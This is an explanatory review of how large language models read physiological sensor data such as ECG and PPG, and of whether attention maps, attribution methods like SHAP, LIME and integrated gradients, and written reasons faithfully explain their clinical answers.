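# Explainability and clinical trust in large language models that interpret physiological sensor data

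## How do language models read body-sensor data, and what would explain their answers?

A physiological signal is a measurement of the body over time, such as heart voltage, pulse, movement or skin temperature. Hospitals have recorded heart signals for more than a century, and watches and rings now record several kinds of signal all day. Older software turns a recording into a label or a score. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can describe it in sentences, usually with reasons such as an irregular rhythm or a resting pulse that has risen since Tuesday. Clinicians can check these reasons more easily than a score alone, but a language model can also write a fluent medical reason that the recording does not support. Explainability is the study of whether people can find out why a model gave its answer, and clinical trust concerns what doctors,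 nurses and patients do with that answer.

### The signals

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A hospital ECG has twelve views of the heart, called leads, and usually lasts ten seconds. A watch usually records one lead for about thirty seconds. Each normal heartbeat produces the same shapes in the same order. The P wave, a low bump, appears as the upper chambers of the heart (the atria) activate. The QRS complex, a tall narrow spike, follows as the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate. Its peak is called R. The broader T wave comes last, as the ventricles recover. The RR interval is the time from one R peak to the next, so an RR interval of 0.8 seconds means 75 beats a minute. Cardiologists also examine the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave, which can rise during a heart attack.

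In atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke, the atria quiver instead of contracting together. A cardiologist therefore looks for missing P waves and irregular RR intervals with no repeating pattern.

Watches and rings mostly rely on photoplethysmography (PPG), which shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back as each pulse of blood passes. PPG gives the timing of pulses but has no P wave or QRS complex, so the interval between pulses is used as a substitute for the RR interval. An accelerometer in the same device measures movement along three axes.

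Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. One common measure is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. For intervals of 800, 840, 790 and 830 milliseconds, the differences are 40, −50 and 40, which gives about 44 milliseconds. A single missed beat can badly distort this value.

Sleep stages are further from the raw signal. A technician in a sleep laboratory looks at brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone, and classifies each thirty-second period as wakefulness, REM sleep or one of three depths of non-REM sleep. A typical watch measures none of these, so it infers the stage from movement and pulse. A language model that cites "Deep sleep: 52 minutes" as evidence is therefore relying on another model's estimate.

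### Five routes into the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each one into a vector of numbers. Sensor signals also have to become tokens or vectors, and they are often long. One minute of the sensor data in *By My Eyes* (2024) contained 18,000 numbers, which took about 90,000 text tokens. Zhang, Ayush and colleagues (2025) reported in *SensorLM* that one day of minute-by-minute watch data takes over 200,000 tokens. Models accept longer inputs now, but developers still nearly always shrink the signal first, and no later explanation can include the data they discard.

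The simplest way to give a language model sensor data is to write the numbers as text, usually as summaries. The system in *On-device Large Multi-modal Agent for Human Activity Recognition* (2025) reduces movement data to features such as the mean, standard deviation and range along each axis. In *A personal health large language model for sleep and fitness coaching*, Belyaeva, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini to coach people using data written as text. Explanations based on this kind of input can cite a value and a date that anyone can look up. But averaging removes detail, so a mean overnight heart rate of 72 could come from a steady rhythm or from atrial fibrillation.

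Plotting sensor data as an image can replace tens of thousands of text tokens with hundreds or thousands of image tokens, according to *Plots Unlock Time-Series Understanding in Multimodal Models* (2024). An explanation can then point to a region of the picture, as cardiologists do when they discuss ECGs. However, the image loses fine timing detail. If a ten-second strip is 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers 10 milliseconds, and a vision encoder that compresses blocks 14 pixels wide handles 140 milliseconds at a time, which is longer than a normal QRS complex.

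Studies differ on whether models do better with pictures or numbers, probably because pictures help when the overall shape matters and text helps when the question depends on exact values. In *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did better with plotted ECGs than with raw numbers. In *HEARTS* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of health signals, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast did about equally well with text and file access and worse with images, though the comparison covered only ten tasks with short recordings. *ViSTA* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used intensive-care vital signs and laboratory values, which are not wearable data. Its untuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model answered questions better from text (39.4% against 35.5% from charts) but predicted kidney injury better from charts (0.63 against 0.51 from text, where 0.5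 is chance and 1 is perfect). GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the kidney task from text (0.74) and charts (0.73).

Sensor signals can be converted into discrete tokens that are added to a language model's vocabulary. *Signal, Image, or Symbolic* (Han, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested ECG-Byte, which maps each voltage in a 12-lead ECG to one of 26 letters and then merges frequent letter sequences into tokens. *HeartcareGPT* (2025) also uses ECG tokens. The tokenizer determines how the signal's structure over time is preserved, according to the survey *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026). An explanation can point to a token, which corresponds to a stretch of one lead. However, the letters record voltage only coarsely. If a recording spans 2.6 millivolts from lowest to highest point, each letter covers 0.1 millivolts, and a small P wave may be only one or two letters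 tall. Han and colleagues also rescaled each recording to its own minimum and maximum, which removes the absolute voltage, so a model that cites "high QRS voltage" after receiving such tokens cannot have measured it.

The fourth route uses an encoder, a separate neural network that turns the signal into vectors, and an adapter, a small trained layer that converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. *LLM-Powered Personalized Glycemic Assessment in Type 2 Diabetes with Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) applies this design to wearables, and *OpenTSLM* (2025) applies it to sleep, movement and ECG recordings. Such systems are called time-series language models because they take the signal directly as input. On long recordings, they can do much better than models that receive the data as text. *LENS* (2025), which presents a system that writes mental-health narratives from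 sensor data, compares the same 14-billion-parameter model trained with and without an encoder. On individual questions, the score for word overlap with the reference answer was 0.60 with the encoder and 0.17 without, but for whole summaries the clinical-alignment scores were nearly equal, at 0.60 with it and 0.58 without.

Encoders usually cut a signal into short patches and turn each patch into a vector, so an explanation can at best point to a patch. Nobody can read a P wave off the vector. In the encoder pipelines that Han and colleagues tested, the language model received the whole ECG as a single token.

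An agent avoids most of this by running code on the data. PHIA, the agent in Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues' *Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (2024), writes Python and sees only the results. The agent in UCI's *An LLM-Powered Agent for Physiological Data Analysis* uses analysis tools to estimate heart rate from PPG, and its errors were far lower than GPT-4o's when its developers compared both with ECG. An explanation can then cite a calculation that a reader can rerun. However, the model receives only what the code returns about the signal, and the code may use bad data. In *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (2026), Heydari, Gu and colleagues had their agent write an analysis plan before the code, so that people can inspect both. The agent's plans scored 66.5% on handling data availability properly, compared with 5.3% for plans from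 the base Gemini 2 model. Many of the agent's plans could still average a week of data without accounting for three nights when the watch was charging.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *AskWearables*, go further and don't let the model write code. It can only choose among eight fixed, tested operations, and the answer comes back with warnings about missing or stale data. Across nine models and 100 questions about synthetic wearable records, accuracy was 14 points higher than with the whole record in the prompt. The margin fell to about 7 points when they excluded runs that hit the output limit and a question whose reference answer matched their own rule. On PHIA's answerable questions, their system did worse than putting the raw record in the prompt, 50% against 56%. All three authors work for the company that built the system. The fixed operations make every number traceable,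 but the system can't answer questions they don't cover.

### Three kinds of explanation

An attention map displays attention weights. A transformer, the network design behind these models, updates the vector at each position by mixing in vectors from other positions, and the attention weight is the share that each position gets. The share that position *i* gives to position *j* is exp(*q_i*·*k_j*/√*d*), divided by the sum of that expression over all the positions available to *i*. Here *q_i* and *k_j* are vectors that the model computes for the two positions, and *d* is their length. A researcher can colour an ECG by these shares, but the model computes many sets of them in every layer, so the researcher has to pick one map or average them. If the whole ten-second ECG enters the language model as one token, the model's attention map has a single weight for the entire recording.

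Attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. One simple method blanks out half a second of signal, records how far the probability of "atrial fibrillation" falls, and moves on to the next half second. Attribution is a post-hoc explanation because a separate procedure computes the scores after the model has answered. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025), in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, argue that attribution fails on language models because of their complexity, and note that the same input can produce different answers on different runs. This argument seems too strong, because a researcher can score the probability of one fixed answer, which does not depend on random variation between runs. The objection is stronger for a long free-text report, which has no obvious single number to explain.

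Written reasons are the text in which a model justifies its answer, including any step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) that comes before it. They use clinical language and are the only explanation most users will see. The model generates them one token at a time, like all its text, and nothing in that process compares them with the recording. Mesinovic and colleagues warn that step-by-step explanations are often not factually grounded. An agent's code is also written by the model, but it was run, so it is the actual source of the numbers it returned.

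### Grounded, faithful, plausible

An explanation is grounded if the finding it cites is present in the recording. Someone can check this by measuring the recording, without knowing anything about the model.

An explanation is faithful to the model if it names what actually produced the answer. This is much harder to establish. The usual tool is a perturbation test, in which a researcher changes or removes part of the input or the reasoning and observes whether the answer changes. How much the test reveals depends heavily on which change the researcher makes. Han and colleagues added light noise and slow drift to 12-lead ECGs and found that the scores of their small models barely changed. They inferred that the language model makes limited use of the signal. They may be right, but a good model should also give the same answer when the noise doesn't affect the diagnosis. Substituting another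 patient's ECG would be a more informative test. Researchers also can't simply have another language model do the checking, since Li and colleagues judged automated grading of intermediate steps too unreliable for absolute evaluation.

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a knowledgeable reader, whether or not it is grounded or faithful. Researchers can test plausibility by asking such readers whether the explanation convinces them.

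Suppose a model outputs "irregular RR intervals, so atrial fibrillation". The following cases are invented, but none of them is exotic.

Suppose a model is given a photograph of a hospital ECG and says it shows atrial fibrillation because the RR intervals are irregular and the P waves are missing. Both findings are correct, and a cardiologist agrees with the explanation. But the model copied the diagnosis from the ECG machine's own reading, "atrial fibrillation", printed along the top of the page. The explanation is grounded and plausible, but it is not faithful to how the model reached its answer. Cropping out the printed line would reveal the copying if the answer then changed.

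Suppose an agent analyzes a PPG recording from a watch whose wearer was washing up. The peak-detection code counts jolts of the wrist as pulses and returns very uneven intervals, and the model bases its answer on them. An explanation that cites those intervals is faithful, because they did produce the answer. It also sounds right to a cardiologist who sees only the explanation. But it is not grounded, because the underlying pulse in the recording is regular.

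In a third case, the model receives a clean single-lead ECG from a healthy 20-year-old whose heart speeds up and slows down with each breath, which is normal. The intervals are irregular, so the sentence is grounded, and a perturbation test confirms that the model's answer depends on them, so it is also faithful. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the irregular intervals, and a cardiologist looking at the trace rejects it at once because every beat has a P wave before it.

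An explanation can pass all three tests and still accompany a wrong diagnosis. Frequent early beats from the atria also make the rhythm irregular, and their P waves can overlap the preceding T waves, so a careful reader may miss them too.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Appropriate reliance is the behaviour of following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Writers on medical AI do not always distinguish the two, and some use "trust" for a property of the software. Mesinovic and colleagues, for instance, adopt a definition of trust as an AI system's ability to satisfy certain measures of confidence in its predictions.

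Users can trust one system's answers much more than another's even when they rate both as about equally grounded in the data. Heydari and colleagues had 17 users compare answers to personal health questions from a specialist agent and from the base Gemini model. The users marked 96.9% of the agent's answers as trustworthy, against 38.7% for the base model, but gave the two similar ratings for how well the answers were grounded in the data. They also found the agent's citations more credible, which may account for much of the gap in trust. More credible citations could be a good reason to trust the agent more, but the ratings don't measure whether users would have caught a wrong answer.

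Suppose a model reads 90 of 100 ECGs correctly. One doctor likes the model and accepts every answer, so gets 90 right. A second doctor thinks poorly of it and checks every trace. She accepts 88 of the 90 correct answers and replaces 7 of the 10 wrong ones with the right diagnosis, so she gets 95 right. She would score lower than the first doctor on a trust questionnaire, but her reliance on the model is better. To see this difference, an experimenter has to include cases the model gets wrong and record what each doctor does with them.

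## Do attention maps show which part of the signal mattered?

An attention map takes almost no extra computation to produce, because a transformer computes the attention weights every time it runs. Drawn over an ECG, the map marks some beats more brightly than others, and readers easily take the bright beats as the model's reasons. The map is faithful if the bright beats are the parts of the signal that produced the answer. Researchers have debated the faithfulness of attention maps since 2019, at first for text models.

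### From weights to a waveform

The attention weights defined in the previous section can be written together as a matrix:

*A* = softmax(*QKᵀ*/√*d*)

Here *Q* and *K* stack the vectors *q* and *k*, and softmax turns each row of scores into shares that add up to 1. These weights then mix a third set of vectors, called values. The output for position *i* is

*h_i* = Σ_j *A_ij* *v_j*

The map displays *A* and leaves out the values, which is where the trouble starts.

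Suppose a model divides a recording into three segments and gives them attention scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose also that the segments' values push the answer towards "atrial fibrillation" by 0.1, 1.0 and 0.1. Multiplying each weight by its value gives contributions of about 0.07, 0.24 and 0.01. The second segment supplies about three-quarters of the total, although the first is nearly three times as bright on the attention map.

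The map would look the same if the first segment's value were −0.1 and counted against the diagnosis. Because the weights always add up to 1, a map can have a bright spot even when nothing in the recording is relevant to the question.

Attention maps are harder to interpret in models with many layers, because after the first layer the vector at each position already contains information from other positions. A high weight on the T wave in the last layer may therefore reflect information about the QRS complex before it. Most transformers also have skip connections, which carry each position's vector past the attention step unchanged, and attention maps do not show this route.

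To draw the weights on a waveform, a researcher has to know which stretch of signal each position came from. The length of that stretch varies widely across the systems in this section. PPG-PT has one position for every 20 milliseconds of pulse signal. ECG-Byte merges an average of about 13 voltage letters into a token, or roughly 50 milliseconds of one lead. LEAP-LLM uses patches of 200 milliseconds. There are also many maps to choose from. Even the tiny PPG-PT has eight layers with eight heads (parallel sets of attention weights) each, which gives 64 maps of the same ten seconds.

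### The dispute over text models

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention in recurrent networks, an older design that processes words in order. The networks classified texts including film reviews, news and hospital discharge summaries. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, words with high attention weights should also score high on other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

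For the first test, they ranked words by gradient, which measures how much the output moves when an input changes slightly. They compared this ranking with the attention ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. With a recurrent network, the average was 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on posts about baseball and hockey. With a simpler network that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both. This is probably because each vector in the simpler network describes one word, whereas vectors in a recurrent network, like those in a transformer, also include information from neighbouring words.

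In the paper's best-known example, from the second test, a network classified a film review as negative, with a score of 0.01, and gave a high weight to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the score stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers and observed how the predictions changed. Larger weights tended to have larger effects, but in many cases a ranking based on gradients predicted those effects better than the size of the weights did. Later attempts to repair attention-based explanations build on this result.

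Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. The component that computes a network's attention weights is trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had detached that component and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides an explanation, though not necessarily the only one.

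Their own tests are more useful than this argument over definitions. They first retrained the networks with equal weights on every word. On business and world news, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention barely improved that network's score, so its attention map can't explain much. For spotting diabetes in discharge summaries, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention did help somewhat on that task.

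They then transferred the learned weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the original network's weights. It scored only 0.503 with weights from a network trained to make the same predictions while attending to different words. This is good evidence that the original weights had picked out informative words. But on a second hospital task, telling acute from chronic anaemia, the deliberately different weights scored 0.932 and the originals 0.931. Since the evidence for attention maps varied by task even with the same kind of network, a general conclusion for or against them does not seem possible.

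In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied whether attention maps increased people's trust in a model and reliance on it, considering only tasks where attention agrees well with other measures of importance. They concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation even for these tasks. Because they studied how people respond to the maps, their result is a problem even for faithful maps.

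### Maps drawn on heart signals

In *Interpretable Pre-Trained Transformers for Heart Time-Series Data*, Davies, Monsen and Mandic (2024) expected attention to be easier to trust on heart signals than on text. A pulse wave is far simpler than a sentence, and they argued that it leaves fewer ways to reach a correct diagnosis. They built PPG-PT for pulse signals and ECG-PT for single-lead ECGs, each with about 443,000 parameters. Both use the design behind GPT, but neither is a language model. They learned by predicting the next sample in a signal, and their vocabulary consists of 101 signal levels.

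When PPG-PT predicted a peak, its first layer gave the most weight to the samples just before it, and its last layer gave the most weight to earlier peaks. On average, attention reached back 0.43 seconds in the first layer and 2.31 seconds in the last, compared with 0.33 and 1.88 seconds in ECG-PT. Davies and colleagues describe this as a gradual broadening, though in both models the distance rose, fell and rose again across the layers.

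Individual attention heads in the last layer tracked recognisable features of the signal. In an example PPG recording, one head attended mostly to the peaks, another to the troughs and a third to the dicrotic notch, the small dip on the falling side of each pulse. In an example ECG, separate heads tracked the R peaks, the P waves and the start of the QRS complex. These patterns suggest that the models had learned the shape of a heartbeat. But the task was to continue a repeating wave, and attending to the same point in earlier beats is an obvious way to do that. A clinician can't tell from these patterns how the model would reach a diagnosis.

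Davies and colleagues also fine-tuned both models to detect atrial fibrillation in 35 hospital patients. The models scored 0.99 from ECG and 0.93 from PPG, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then subtracted the attention weights before fine-tuning from those after it. In their examples, attention had risen where a beat came earlier or later than expected. They present the resulting maps as the reason for the classification, and call the fine-tuned models fully explainable.

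That claim is too strong because the fine-tuning also changed the values in the last layer, which the subtraction ignores. In atrial fibrillation, irregular timing and missing P waves usually occur together on an ECG, so a model that puts extra weight on the gap between two beats could be using either. The maps were also not checked with a perturbation test.

ECG-Byte uses a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, which receives two seconds of a 12-lead hospital ECG as about 500 tokens. In *ECG-Byte*, Han, Duan and colleagues (2024) found that attention fell mostly on the text and was nearly uniform across the signal tokens. They note that models combining images and language also often place little attention on the image. They caution that attention may not show which parts of the input contributed to the output.

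The model may have ignored the ECG, but the attention map can't establish that. Segments with equal weights can contribute different amounts. If each weight in the earlier example were one-third, the second segment would still contribute ten times as much as either of the others. ECG-Byte also places the question after the signal, so the question's tokens can pick up information from the ECG in early layers and pass it to the answer in later ones. Attention would then fall on the text even though the answer depended on the ECG.

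*ECG-ABCDE* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses small language models, including Llama-3.2-1B. Its ECG-aBcDe encoding finds the turning points in each lead and writes each one's voltage as a lowercase letter and the time to the next as a capital. An attention map can therefore show attention to an interval as well as to a point. The encoding loses detail, so the researchers draw the map on an ECG rebuilt from the letters. Rounding errors stretch the rebuilt trace along the time axis, which the researchers correct by lining up its R peaks with those of the original.

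Xia and colleagues' evidence is one example, a question about supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles. Several R peaks and intervals received much more weight than other points, and they infer that the model found the R peaks and analysed the RR intervals, as a cardiologist would. However, the trace usually turns several times between one R peak and the next, so the model would have to add up several capitals to get an RR interval, and the map can't show whether it did. In a separate experiment, the same Llama model was trained to count the letters between two markers, and even after 200,000 training examples it was right only 65% of the time at the longest distances. ECG-aBcDe removes the need for most of that counting, but the result is still a reason to want more evidence than an attention map before concluding that the model analyses intervals.

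### LEAP-LLM: the map and the intervention

*LEAP-LLM* (Agarwal, Shen and colleagues, November 2026) provides much better evidence. LEAP-LLM is a language model for 12-lead hospital ECGs, with versions built on Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. An encoder turns each lead into 99 overlapping patches. Two modules, both guided by the user's question, then compress the patches into tokens for the language model. The Lead Branch produces 12 tokens, each summarising one lead over the whole ten seconds. The Temporal Branch produces 99 tokens, each summarising all the leads at one time position.

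The attention maps come from the Temporal Branch, which weighs the leads against one another at each moment. Agarwal and colleagues compared patients with damage to the lower wall of the heart (inferior infarction) and the front wall (anterior infarction). The attention followed the pattern cardiologists look for, in leads II, III and aVF for inferior infarction and leads V1 to V4 for anterior infarction. It was strongest just before the QRS complex, with a second peak around the ST segment.

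They also kept each ECG fixed and changed only the question. When asked about inferior infarction, the model put 79.8% of its attention on the inferior leads and 7.7% on the anterior ones. When asked about anterior infarction, it put 9.1% on the inferior leads and 78.4% on the anterior ones. A good ECG reader would also check different leads for different questions, but about three-quarters of the 2,082 recordings in this test came from people with no infarction. The map mostly shows which leads are relevant to the question, and it could look just as medically sensible for a patient without an infarction as for a patient with one.

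Agarwal and colleagues say that attention weights do not establish causal importance, and they measured it with an intervention. They replaced the tokens for chosen leads with the average token for the same lead across many patients, then measured how far the likelihood of the correct answer fell. Using the average removes information specific to the patient while keeping the input similar to the language model's training data.

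| Tokens replaced | Fall in likelihood, inferior infarction | Fall in likelihood, anterior infarction |
|---|---|---|
| Inferior leads (II, III, aVF) | 50.5% | 5.5% |
| Anterior leads (V1–V4) | 6.8% | 55.0% |
| Three random leads | 17.2% | 17.6% |
| All 12 leads | 73.5% | 80.7% |
| 12 random time tokens | −0.2% | −0.2% |

The crossed pattern is hard to explain unless the language model really used the matching leads. The arithmetic of the ECG makes it more convincing still. Lead III equals lead I minus twice aVL, and lead II can be computed from lead I and aVR in a similar way. The original recording therefore contains the inferior leads twice over, and the model still lost half its confidence in the right answer when those three tokens lost their content. It was depending on those tokens in particular. (The measure is likelihood, so a 50% fall does not mean that half the diagnoses changed.)

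The intervention validates the maps only indirectly, because the maps show weights inside the Temporal Branch, while the replacements that mattered were of tokens from the Lead Branch. Replacing 12 of the Temporal Branch's 99 tokens had no effect. This may be because the tokens are redundant, since neighbouring patches overlap by half and each heartbeat resembles the next. The branch as a whole does contribute, as a version of the model without it scored 74.3% on one outside benchmark, against 90.6% for the full model. But the researchers chose the 12 tokens at random rather than targeting those around the QRS complex and ST segment, where attention peaked. There is therefore strong evidence that LEAP-LLM relies on the right group of leads, but only the attention maps support the claim that it relies on the right moments in the heartbeat.

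### Combining attention with its effect

If the weight is misleading because it leaves out what the position contributes, the natural repair is to put the contribution back. Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *HealthCAT*, do this for wearable data. HealthCAT is a transformer that classifies recordings and is not a language model. Its explanations use an existing method called AttentiveCAT, which scores time step *t* as

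*s_t* = Σ_l *α_t*(*l*) × [*g_t*(*l*) · *h_t*(*l*)]

Here *l* is the layer, *α* is the attention weight averaged over heads, *h* is the vector at that time step, and *g* is the gradient of the class score with respect to that vector. The product of *g* and *h* estimates how much the time step raises or lowers the class score, an approach similar to Grad-CAM, a method for image networks. This estimate is then multiplied by the attention weight, as in the three-segment example, where the same step ranked the second segment first. Unlike an attention weight, the result can be negative, so it separates evidence for a class from evidence against it.

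Yu and colleagues tested the scores on a week of wrist-movement data from each of 206 adolescents, where the task was to predict whether their weight was in a healthy range. When they blanked out the lowest-scoring three-quarters of the hours, F1 was 0.758, compared with 0.635 when they blanked out three-quarters at random. On overnight wristband recordings from 100 adults, where the task was to detect disturbed breathing in sleep, the figures were 0.725 and 0.659.

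So the scores do find informative hours, but it is less clear whether they show what HealthCAT itself used. The selected hours also helped a GRU, a recurrent network with a different design (0.704 against 0.594), which suggests that they contain information about weight that many models could use. The F1 score was also higher with 75% of the hours blanked than with 50%. The authors think that the blanking filtered out noise. The pattern of blanks may also have carried information, since the scores that determined it came from a model that had processed the whole week. The selected hours were compared with random hours, not with hours chosen by plain attention, so the result doesn't show that adding the gradient improved the map.

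Attention attribution takes a different approach and measures the effect of the weights on the output. The researcher scales the attention matrix up from zero to its actual values and adds up how the output responds along the way:

Attr(*A*) = *A* × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*αA*)/∂*A*] d*α*

Here *F* is the model's output, *α* is the scaling factor, and the multiplication is element by element. This is integrated gradients applied to attention weights instead of inputs. The attributions add up to *F*(*A*) − *F*(0), so each one is a share of the change in output when the attention weights go from zero to their actual values.

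Ouyang, Chen and Epps (2026), in *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection*, point out that this sum means little unless *F*(0) is neutral. It isn't neutral in an ordinary transformer, because when a researcher sets one head to zero, the other heads keep working and the skip connections still carry the input forward. They therefore built a model with a single head and no skip connection around it. The model is a small classifier, again not a language model, that uses head movements, eye movements and pupil size from smart glasses to detect when a person switches tasks.

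With attention set to zero, the model outputs 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to an undecided 0.5. In one two-second window, a long period without head movement had an attribution of −0.423, which lowered the output to 0.001. Readers can follow that subtraction, but plain attention maps don't let them trace an output this way. The attributions were also fairly stable. The researchers trained 165 versions of the model on different participants and from different random starting points, and agreement between single versions was 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

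Ouyang and colleagues then trained new models on selected types of event. A model trained only on the top-ranked type, the head held still, had an AUC of 0.891 (0.5 is chance), while one trained on the seven lowest-ranked types together had an AUC of 0.776. As with HealthCAT, this shows that the highly ranked events are informative, but it is weaker evidence about the original model because retraining produces a different one. The study also had only 11 participants.

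The architecture is a bigger limitation. Large language models have many attention heads and a skip connection in every layer, and removing these from a trained model would break it. Attention attribution can still be computed for such models, but it measures change from a baseline at which the model already favours some answer.

### What a map has to survive

An attention map can count as evidence of what a model used only if attention matters to that model. The easiest check is Wiegreffe and Pinter's test, which gives every part of the input equal weight. If accuracy stays about the same, there is little point in testing the map further. The map should also look much the same when developers retrain the model from another random start.

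The decisive test is to alter a bright region of the signal and check whether the answer changes more than it does when a dim region of the same size is altered. The altered signal should still look like a real recording. For the atrial fibrillation version of PPG-PT, a researcher could move a late pulse to the time when it was due. The test would be unusually clean for ECG-aBcDe, which encodes timing in capital letters, separately from voltage. A researcher could swap the capitals between a fast ECG and a normal one and leave the voltages unchanged. If the answer about tachycardia did not switch with the capitals, the explanation based on RR intervals would be wrong.

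The change also has to reach the part of the model shown in the map, and the result has to hold for individual recordings. LEAP-LLM's figures are averages over groups of patients, but a doctor would see one map for one patient. An average fall of 50% could include many patients for whom the leads highlighted on the map made no difference.

LEAP-LLM's result for groups of leads is the best from any of these language models, and it covers two kinds of infarction on 12-lead hospital ECGs. The result doesn't carry over to a watch, which has only one lead, so an attention map can only be used to claim that certain moments mattered. LEAP-LLM's one test of time tokens found no effect.

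## What can attribution methods applied after the answer reveal?

The strongest evidence about LEAP-LLM came from an experiment that replaced some of its tokens and measured the effect on its answer. Attribution methods extend this idea to every part of an input. They don't need attention weights, so researchers can apply them to many kinds of model. *Exploring the Applications of Explainability in Wearable Data Analytics* (2024), a review of 25 studies published between 2018 and 2022, found that methods applied after the answer, including SHAP, were prominent in wearable research.

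### Removing features and dividing the credit

Suppose a classifier estimates the risk of atrial fibrillation from two features of a watch recording. It outputs 0.10 when it has neither feature, 0.50 with an irregular pulse alone, 0.20 with a high resting heart rate alone, and 0.80 with both. An attribution method has to divide the rise of 0.70 between the two features.

Occlusion, the simplest method, removes one feature at a time from the complete input. Without the irregular pulse, the risk falls from 0.80 to 0.20, so that feature scores 0.60. Without the high heart rate, it falls to 0.50, so that feature scores 0.30. The scores add up to 0.90, which is more than the total rise in risk. Together, the two features raise the risk by 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects, and occlusion counts this extra amount twice.

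Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid the double counting by averaging over every order in which the features could arrive. If the irregular pulse arrives first, it raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.50, a gain of 0.40. If it arrives second, it raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.80, a gain of 0.60. Its credit is the average, 0.50. The high heart rate adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second, so its credit is 0.20. The two credits add up to exactly 0.70. For *n* features, the credit of feature *i* is

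*φ_i* = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*)]

*S* runs over every group of features that excludes *i*, and *f* is the model's output given only the features in brackets. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a family of methods for computing or approximating Shapley values. Exact computation generally considers every possible group of features. Twenty features already form about a million groups, and a ten-second, 12-lead ECG sampled 500 times a second contains 60,000 numbers. Researchers therefore approximate the values, or they score whole segments or summary features such as heart-rate variability.

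LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results, with more weight on copies that resemble the original. The simple model's coefficients are the scores. In the example, suppose the copy with both features has a weight of 1, the copies with one feature have a weight of ½, and the copy with neither has a weight of ¼. The scores are then 0.53 and 0.23. With equal weights they would be 0.50 and 0.20, so the scores depend partly on the choice of weights, which is unrelated to the patient.

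### Following the gradient

Integrated gradients, which Ouyang and colleagues applied to attention weights, normally works on the input itself. It starts from a baseline input *x′* that stands for "no signal" and moves in small steps to the real recording *x*. At each step the researcher computes how sensitive the output is to each input value. The score for value *i* is

IG_*i* = (*x_i* − *x′_i*) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*))/∂*x_i*] d*α*

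where *F* is the model's output and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the recording. The scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), so they explain the difference from the baseline and nothing else.

Grad-CAM is for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image or signal. The last convolutional layer produces a set of coarse maps, each showing where one learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and resizes the result to match the input.

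Stretching a heatmap to fit the image can make it look more precise than it is. In *X-Beat*, Tahsin, Adarbah and Noore (2026) applied Grad-CAM to ResNet-50, a standard image network that read ECG images 224 pixels wide. At that size, the network's last convolutional layer outputs a 7 by 7 grid, so the whole heatmap comes from 49 numbers. If the image spans ten seconds, each column of the grid covers about 1.4 seconds, longer than most heartbeats, so the heatmap can't single out an ST segment.

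### When only text comes back

Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM require the model's internal values, so a researcher can't use them on a commercial model that returns only text. They also fail for agents, because gradients don't pass through the Python code that an agent runs.

Occlusion, LIME and the general form of SHAP need only a way to change the input and a number from the output. Some services return the probability of each word, which provides that number. If the service returns only text, the researcher can ask the same question many times and count how often the answer is atrial fibrillation. This is slow and noisy. With 100 repeats, a share near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and scoring 50 segments of one recording takes 5,000 queries.

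Asking a language model for the scores takes much less computation. Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the XAI Gap*, tried this with two small models, Mistral 7B and LLaMA3 8B, on Fitbit-style data about activity, sleep and heart rate. A separate classifier had sorted the data into positive and negative well-being, and the language models had to produce LIME-style scores explaining its results. Without examples, the rank correlation with the real LIME scores was 0.13 for Mistral and 0.01 for LLaMA3, close to guessing. With several worked examples in the prompt, it rose to 0.74 and 0.92. However, the test had only 20 cases, and LIME may rank much the same features first for most people. If so, a language model could score well by copying the usual ranking from the examples.

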